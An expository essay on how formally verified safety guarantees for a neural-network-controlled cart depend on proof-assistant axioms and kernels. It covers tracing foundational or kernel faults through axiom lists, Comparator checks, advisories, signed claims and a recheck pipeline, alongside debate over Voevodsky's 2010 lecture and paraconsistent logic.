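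In *Translating Proofs from an Impredicative Type System to a Predicative One* (2023), Thiago Felicissimo, Frédéric Blanqui and Ashish Kumar Barnawal translated proofs from Matita to Agda, whose core has no propositions that quantify over all propositions. The proofs included one that there is always a prime between a number and its double. Such a translation fails if a proof needs propositions of that kind. If it succeeds, the proof cannot have relied on a contradiction that depends on them.

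### How little the cart proof needs

Lean's command for printing axioms would probably list all three standard axioms for the cart theorem, because Mathlib uses them to build the real numbers. The cart argument doesn't need them, since it also works with fractions alone. Let a history be a finite list of fractions in which each position x is followed by 0.5x + d + w, where d is the network's deviation and w is the disturbance, each at most 0.2 in absolute value. The claim is that a history that starts on the track never leaves it.

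1. Suppose that some history contains a position off the track. Take the first one. It is not the starting position.
2. The position before it is on the track, so its absolute value is at most 1.
3. The absolute value of the position in question is then at most 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. That is on the track after all, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses arithmetic with fractions, a way to encode a list as a number, and the principle that a finite list with a bad entry has a first bad entry. It doesn't need infinite sets, the axiom of choice or universes. The proof also covers positions given by real numbers, because an earlier argument shows that any violation with real numbers leads to one with fractions.

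The principle about first bad entries is a weak form of induction called bounded induction. It covers only properties that a program can test by searching up to a stated limit. Even Edward Nelson, who doubted ordinary induction, accepted it. His *Predicative Arithmetic* (1986) shows how to interpret bounded induction in Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axiom. If Robinson arithmetic is consistent, then the theory with bounded induction is also consistent, and its universal theorems are therefore true. This proof of the cart's safety would still hold if Lean's theory, set theory or even Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

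The bound on the network, |d| ≤ 0.2, needs separate support, which the two-leaf certificate provides for the two-neuron network. Checking a certificate for a large network would take far longer, but it would still need only arithmetic on fractions and no stronger axioms.

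## Detecting a foundational error and tracing what it affects

Most guarantees depend on more mathematics than the cart's does. The owner of such a guarantee needs to know how an error in the foundations would be detected and which proofs it would invalidate.

### What a search can settle

A program can list all the derivations of a theory in order of length and stop at the first that ends in 0 = 1. If the theory is inconsistent, the program stops after finitely many steps, and the derivation it found proves the inconsistency. If the theory is consistent, the program runs forever. The search can never prove consistency, because however long it has run, a contradiction might still come later in the list.

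Searching every possible derivation for a contradiction quickly becomes infeasible. With 100 symbols there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and derivations in a proof assistant are usually much longer. People and AI systems instead look where a contradiction seems likely, which is faster but doesn't rule out even short contradictions.

Anyone can confirm a reported contradiction by running a small file. If an independent checker rejects the file, the fault is probably in a program and not in the theory. But agreement between checkers can mislead. Nanoda accepted the proof of False that exploited the official Lean kernel's fault in recognising propositions, so someone who compared only those two programs might have blamed Lean's theory.

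### Why logic alone cannot localise an error

In an inconsistent theory, every statement follows from the contradiction, whether true or false, so asking which theorems follow from it does not show which ones the error affects. It is more useful to check which axioms and rules a particular stored proof used. A proof that never used a faulty axiom is still valid in the theory without that axiom.

Suppose a workshop has verified three machines in one theory. The first proof uses only standard axioms. The second also uses the axiom that (a/b) · b = a for all numbers, including b = 0. The third takes as an axiom a bound on an explicitly defined network, and nobody has noticed that the bound is false. When someone derives 0 = 1 from the division axiom, the records show that only the second proof used it. The third proof's axioms are also contradictory, so a proof that doesn't depend on a known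 contradiction may still rest on inconsistent axioms.

Inconsistency often comes from a combination of axioms rather than a single one. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives the example of an axiom about functions on lists. It states that if a function f works on lists of every type, then applying a function g to each element before f gives the same result as applying it after f. This is plausible for ordinary programs, but Lean's standard axioms allow a counterexample, an f that returns the empty list for lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists unchanged.

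If g turns the only element of a list of another type into 42, applying g and then f gives the empty list. Applying f first leaves the original list unchanged, so g then gives [42]. The axiom therefore implies that the empty list equals [42]. The contradiction requires the new axiom together with some of the standard ones, so only proofs that use all of these axioms are exposed to it. Even an exposed proof may be sound, because it may use each axiom harmlessly.

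### Axiom lists and oracle tags

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through the lemmas in its proof. A second command can make the build fail if that list changes. Whoever maintains the cart's guarantee would then notice if a library update made the proof depend on a new axiom.

Rocq's counterpart, `Print Assumptions`, also reports whether the user turned off a safety check, but it fails to do so for certain combinations of modules, which the developers list among their unfixed bugs.

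Isabelle and HOL4 normally discard the proof, so they attach the record to the theorem itself. An oracle is an outside program whose answers the proof assistant accepts as theorems, and each such theorem carries a tag with the oracle's name. Every inference rule copies the tags of its premises to its conclusion. If the cart's bound carries the tag "Marabou" and the rest of the argument has no tags, the final safety theorem carries that tag too. HOL Light keeps only a single list of all the axioms added in a session, without showing which theorem used which axiom.

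A tag conveys only what its author put in the name, so "Marabou" alone does not identify the version or the network. Stating the bound as a hypothesis of the theorem records the dependency better, because it becomes part of the statement and every checker has to keep it.

An axiom list can also be incomplete. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used Lean's compiled evaluation on a program that reads a random byte and returns "true" if the byte is at least 128. He stated one theorem that the result is false and another that it is true. Lean ran the program separately for each, so about one time in four both proofs succeeded and together gave a contradiction. The printed list of axioms was empty. Carneiro suggested turning the built-in function responsible into an axiom, so that it would appear in the list. The current manual describes a similar solution, in which the function refers to an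 axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`.

Newer versions of Lean make tracing easier. According to Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual page of a commercial checking service, Lean 4.29 and later create separately named axioms for each theorem that uses `native_decide`. The page warns against allowing these axioms by name pattern when checking untrusted code, because an attacker can give a false axiom a matching name.

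*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) shows how axiom lists can narrow a search. It covers 635 published proofs by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Eleven used `native_decide`, so an auditor would need to re-examine only those eleven after a fault in compiled evaluation like the one Trail of Bits found. The released "proofs" from a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs, so there was nothing to trace.

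Axiom lists do not show most of the eight Lean faults of summer 2026. A proof of False that exploits the kernel needs no extra axiom, so its list is empty or contains only the standard three. The owner needs the proof itself to trace these faults.

### Exported proofs and Comparator

An exported Lean proof is a file that contains every declaration the theorem depends on. Other checkers can read it years later, and a program can search it for features that axiom lists don't show, such as nested data types.

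The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains how to check an export when the proof's author may be dishonest. The owner writes a file, Challenge, that states the theorem without a proof. The author submits a file, Solution, with the same statement and a proof.

1. It builds and exports both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on the computer.
2. It compares every definition that the statement uses. If Solution has redefined the cart's position as always 0, the check fails here.
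3. It rejects any axiom that the owner has not permitted.
4. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the owner wishes, nanoda.

If all this succeeds, Solution proves the statement in Challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has passed the kernel. The documentation lists six assumptions behind this:

- The owner controls or trusts everything that Challenge imports, and the build settings.
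- The owner has not compiled Solution, or any other untrusted file, beforehand.
- The sandbox and export programs are installed.
- The sandbox works and has no flaw that Solution can exploit.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two is.
- Comparator does not run with administrator rights.

The assumption about earlier compilation is easy to break. An engineer who opens the submitted file in a Lean editor to read it has already run its code, which could have altered Challenge.

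Comparator also cannot check whether a challenge is well posed. Suppose Challenge lets the solution's author define the set of permitted starting positions and asks for a proof that every cart starting there stays on the track. The author can choose the empty set, which makes the claim trivially true. Lean's guidance is therefore to have a person or another program inspect every solution that supplies its own definitions. Separately, the Lean Language Reference warns that external checkers cannot recheck compiled evaluation, because they have no access to the compiler.

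### Checks on the kernel's own rules

Since version 4.34.0, Lean's kernel has checked some of what it generates. To define a function on the natural numbers by recursion, a user supplies a value for 0 and a step that takes n and the result for n and returns the result for n + 1. The kernel generates the rule that carries out the recursion. The exploits of the equality cache produced a similar rule that left out one of the step's arguments, the result for the smaller case.

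A step that lacks an argument evaluates to a function that still takes that argument. This function has a valid type, so the new check has to test whether the output has the *right* type, not just whether it has one. According to the Lean Language Reference, the check rejects only declarations that were already malformed, so honest users lose nothing. It examines the generated rule rather than the code that produced it, so it could also catch mistakes with other causes.

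Exporting a proof gives less protection if an old kernel rechecks it. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, Lean versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 read the exported proof, regenerated the same broken rule and accepted the proof. Checkers that independently construct the rule rejected it.

### Advisories

Owners can respond to a fault only if they hear of it. Brossard announced the nested-type fault on a public security mailing list on 2 August 2026, five days after the repair, and advised organisations to recheck their stored proofs with a repaired kernel. He pointed out that standards for aircraft software and road vehicles can accept formal proofs as evidence, and that the fault would undermine any Lean proofs used this way until somebody rechecked them. At the time, the Lean project had not published a security policy or enabled private vulnerability reporting.

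If a program uses an advisory to sort guarantees, the advisory's details matter. Brossard listed the affected versions as those up to 4.31.0. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all versions before 4.32.2 and a preview of 4.33.0. An owner who had used version 4.32.1 and relied on Brossard's range would have left a faulty check in place. Brossard also wrote that no stable release contained the repair, although the Lean Language Reference dates version 4.32.2 to 28 July.

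The entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which Lutra Security (2026) reproduce under the same title as VulnCheck's advisory, appeared on 20 August, 23 days after the repaired release. An owner who watched only the catalogue would have kept relying on the faulty kernel in the meantime. The entry is still useful because a program can read its version range. Its severity score of 6.8 out of 10 measures how serious an attack on a computer would be, so it is little help in judging what depends on a particular proof.

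### Signed claims

*About Trust and Proof*, by Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, proposes the Distributed Assertion Management Framework (DAMF) for keeping such records across different tools. A claim in DAMF consists of a theorem, the outside lemmas its proof used, and the tool and version that checked it. A person or service signs the claim cryptographically. DAMF stores it under a hash of its content, so any change to the claim changes its address.

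For the cart, one claim might be that a particular version of Marabou has confirmed the bound for the network with a given hash. Another might be that Lean 4.35.0 has accepted a proof that the cart stays on its track if the bound holds. An owner who trusts both signers and both tools can combine the claims, because the first establishes the bound that the second assumes. If someone later finds that version of Marabou unsound, the owner removes it from the trusted tools and can no longer use the claim about the bound, which leaves the safety theorem without a premise.

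DAMF's lookup program lists every chain of claims that leads to a theorem, with the signers and tools in each. If a second verifier has also confirmed the bound, the owner can see that the guarantee still holds without Marabou.

Al Wardani and colleagues demonstrated the framework on the theorem that the nth Fibonacci number equals n² only when n is 0, 1 or 12. They used Coq to prove that the Fibonacci number is larger than n² for every n from 13 onwards, the programming language λProlog to compute the earlier values, and Abella to combine the results. The proof assistants use different languages, so the translations between them are signed claims too. The researchers wrote these translations by hand for the demonstration.

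A signature proves who made a claim but not that the named tool ran. DAMF is also meant to make rechecking unnecessary, which is attractive when a proof is as large as the two-petabyte certificate that Al Wardani and colleagues mention. But if the owner of a safety guarantee stops trusting a tool, a signed claim without its proof leaves them nothing to recheck.

### A pipeline for the cart

A practical system for the cart can combine these parts. At acceptance, the owner stores the following items.

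| Stored item | Use after a reported fault |
|---|---|
| Formal statement and all its definitions | confirming what the proof establishes |
| Exported proof | rechecking with a repaired kernel |
| Axiom list | finding proofs that use a discredited axiom |
| Network file, query and certificate | rechecking the imported bound |
| Versions of kernel, checkers, verifier, compiler and libraries | comparison with an advisory |
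| Results the proof uses, and guarantees that use it | passing on a withdrawal |
| Author of the proof, human or automatic | deciding how urgent a recheck is |

Whenever someone reports a fault in one of the listed programs or axioms, the pipeline sorts every guarantee into one of three groups.

- *Unaffected.* The fault could not have influenced the acceptance. For example, the free-variable fault did not affect checks with Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference notes, so guarantees accepted that way belong here.
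- *Rechecked.* The fault could have influenced the acceptance, but a repaired program has since accepted the same proof.
- *Withdrawn.* The repaired program rejects the proof, or nobody can recheck it. Any guarantee that depends on the result goes into this group too, unless it has other support.

The controller may still be safe, but the owner should stop relying on a withdrawn guarantee and, for example, switch on a run-time monitor.

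Lean's soundness repairs of summer 2026 would have triggered the pipeline four times in a month. For proofs as small as the cart's, rechecking all of them each time takes less effort than working out which are unaffected. Identifying the unaffected ones saves more work when the proofs are very large or depend on compiled code.

### A run on a kernel fault

Suppose that on 23 July 2026 the owner accepted the ordinary cart proof with Lean 4.32.1. That day, an automatic gate also accepted a false proof that the outward-pushing cart is safe. This proof exploited the nested-type fault, which was still unknown. A third guarantee, for another machine, came from Isabelle.

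On 28 July, Lean 4.32.2 comes out with the repair. The pipeline compares versions and marks the Isabelle guarantee as unaffected. It then replays both Lean proofs in the new version and in the latest nanoda. Both programs accept the ordinary cart proof, so the pipeline marks it as rechecked. They reject the other proof, so the pipeline withdraws it and everything that depends on it.

The outward-pushing network may already have been running for five days by then, and the stored dates can only show how long the exposure lasted.

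The run also misses faults that nobody has reported. A proof that exploited the fault in recognising propositions would have passed both programs on 28 July and counted as rechecked. The pipeline would have withdrawn it only after the repair of 21 August. No recheck would catch a contradiction in Lean's theory or a starting range typed backwards.

A rejection can also be harmless. Lean now limits the size of the numbers its kernel computes, so a valid proof with very large numbers may fail until the owner raises the limit. Somebody should therefore investigate each rejection before drawing conclusions about the proof's author.

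### A run on a false network bound

For the other run, suppose that retraining has produced the network

N(x) = 0.4 · ReLU(−x) − 0.9 · ReLU(x).

A faulty verifier has reported that |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 on the track. This is false, because at x = 1 the deviation is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The verifier's developers later announce that this version sometimes reports false bounds.

Rechecking the Lean proof reveals nothing, since the safety theorem does follow from the bound. The pipeline finds the verifier's version in its records and turns to the stored certificate. Suppose the certificate contains the multipliers 1 and −0.6 for x ≥ 0, which were correct for the earlier two-neuron network. As before, d is the deviation, a is ReLU(−x) and b is ReLU(x). For the new network, the multipliers give

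d − 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.1x = 0.

A valid certificate would need an equation that cannot hold when d ≤ −0.2. At x = 1, however, d = −0.4, a = 0 and b = 1, so the left side is −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. The checker rejects the certificate, and the pipeline withdraws the guarantee.

Without a stored certificate, the owner would have to run a repaired verifier or test the network on sample inputs. Testing x = 1 reveals the violation here, but thousands of samples could miss a violation in a very small region.

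Which guarantees have to be withdrawn depends on how the proof introduces the bound. If the bound is a hypothesis, the general theorem is still valid and only the guarantee for this network is lost. If the bound is an axiom that contradicts an explicit definition of the network, the pipeline has to withdraw every guarantee whose axiom list includes that axiom, even those for other machines.

The cart itself is safe. The network moves it from x to 0.1x on the right half of the track and to 0.6x on the left, and the disturbance then shifts it by at most 0.2, so it is never more than 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 from the middle. The owner can restore the guarantee by proving it again from the weaker requirement |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.8.

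The run starts only after somebody reports the verifier's fault. Until then, the false bound looks like any true one in the records. A valid certificate also can't be used to tell whether the deployed network rounds its numbers differently than the verified one or comes from another file.

### Voevodsky's proposal

These records help people recover after an error. In September 2010, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky gave a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton entitled "What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?" A commenter on *But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* (2011) summarised its aim as reinterpreting the type theory of systems like Coq and Agda so that proofs remain reliable even if a theory turns out to be inconsistent.

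For some statements, this could be done by evaluating the proof, which in these systems is a program. A proof that the cart eventually comes within 0.5 of the middle calculates how many steps that takes. If the calculation finishes and gives 3, anyone can simulate three steps and check the position. If the position passes, the result is reliable whether or not the theory is consistent. A proof that relies on a contradiction may run forever, as the one in Coq's termination check did, or produce a number that fails the test.

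This method does not work for claims that something never happens, which include most safety guarantees, because no finite number of evaluations covers every number of steps. In Lean, evaluation can also get stuck at an axiom, because an axiom has no rule for computing with it.

Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the lecture. In a mailing-list exchange recorded in *461* (Andrei, 2011), Joe Shipman called it "embarrassingly ignorant", while Andrei thought that it alone was worth a whole series of meetings he had helped to organise. A contributor to *Voevodsky corr051711,11:12AM-052211,11:05AM* (2011) objected that if arithmetic were inconsistent, there would be a concrete, indisputable proof of this. The contributor thought that taking the possibility seriously meant rejecting most of the mathematics of the last 150 years.

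The first part of this objection is correct and explains why searching for contradictions makes sense, but the second part goes too far. A contributor to the thread *Voevodsky* did not doubt arithmetic but accepted that doubting it is coherent, since anyone can question the assumptions of each consistency proof.

In *PA inconsistencies*, Rodriguez Caballero (2018) agreed with another objection, that Voevodsky's doubts apply equally to his own foundations. UniMath, Voevodsky's library of formal proofs, uses a type theory whose consistency also needs outside support. The objection is convincing against a claim to have found safer axioms, but it is weaker against checking each result separately, because testing a calculated number needs only elementary arithmetic.

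### Logics that contain a contradiction

Roger Witte, a commenter on *Voevodsky on FOM* (2011), thought the argument really favoured paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove everything. He added that type theory might give some protection, because arguments that never involve an inconsistent type should still be safe. He is right about existing proofs, and dependency records can identify the safe ones. But Lean's types do not stop the contradiction from spreading to new proofs, because a contradiction in any type leads to a proof of False.

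Paraconsistent logics prevent a contradiction from implying every statement by giving up one of the usual rules. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a statement can be true, false, or both. Suppose A is both and B is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and not-A is true because A is also false, but B is not true. The rule that derives B from "A or B" and not-A therefore fails, and the standard derivation of every statement from a contradiction fails because it uses that rule.

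Ordinary proofs use that rule constantly, for example when the analysis of a ReLU network rules out a combination of signs. Users of a paraconsistent proof assistant would have to justify such steps differently and rebuild much of the existing libraries. Its designers would also have to restrict other rules to block Curry's argument.

Even in a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction could spread through ordinary algebra. If the theory proves 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives 0 = 0.2, and adding 1 gives 1 = 1.2. The outward-pushing cart at 1.2 would provably be at 1, which is on the track. The logic could protect the cart's guarantee from a paradox about very large sets, but only if the paradox never led to a false equation between numbers.
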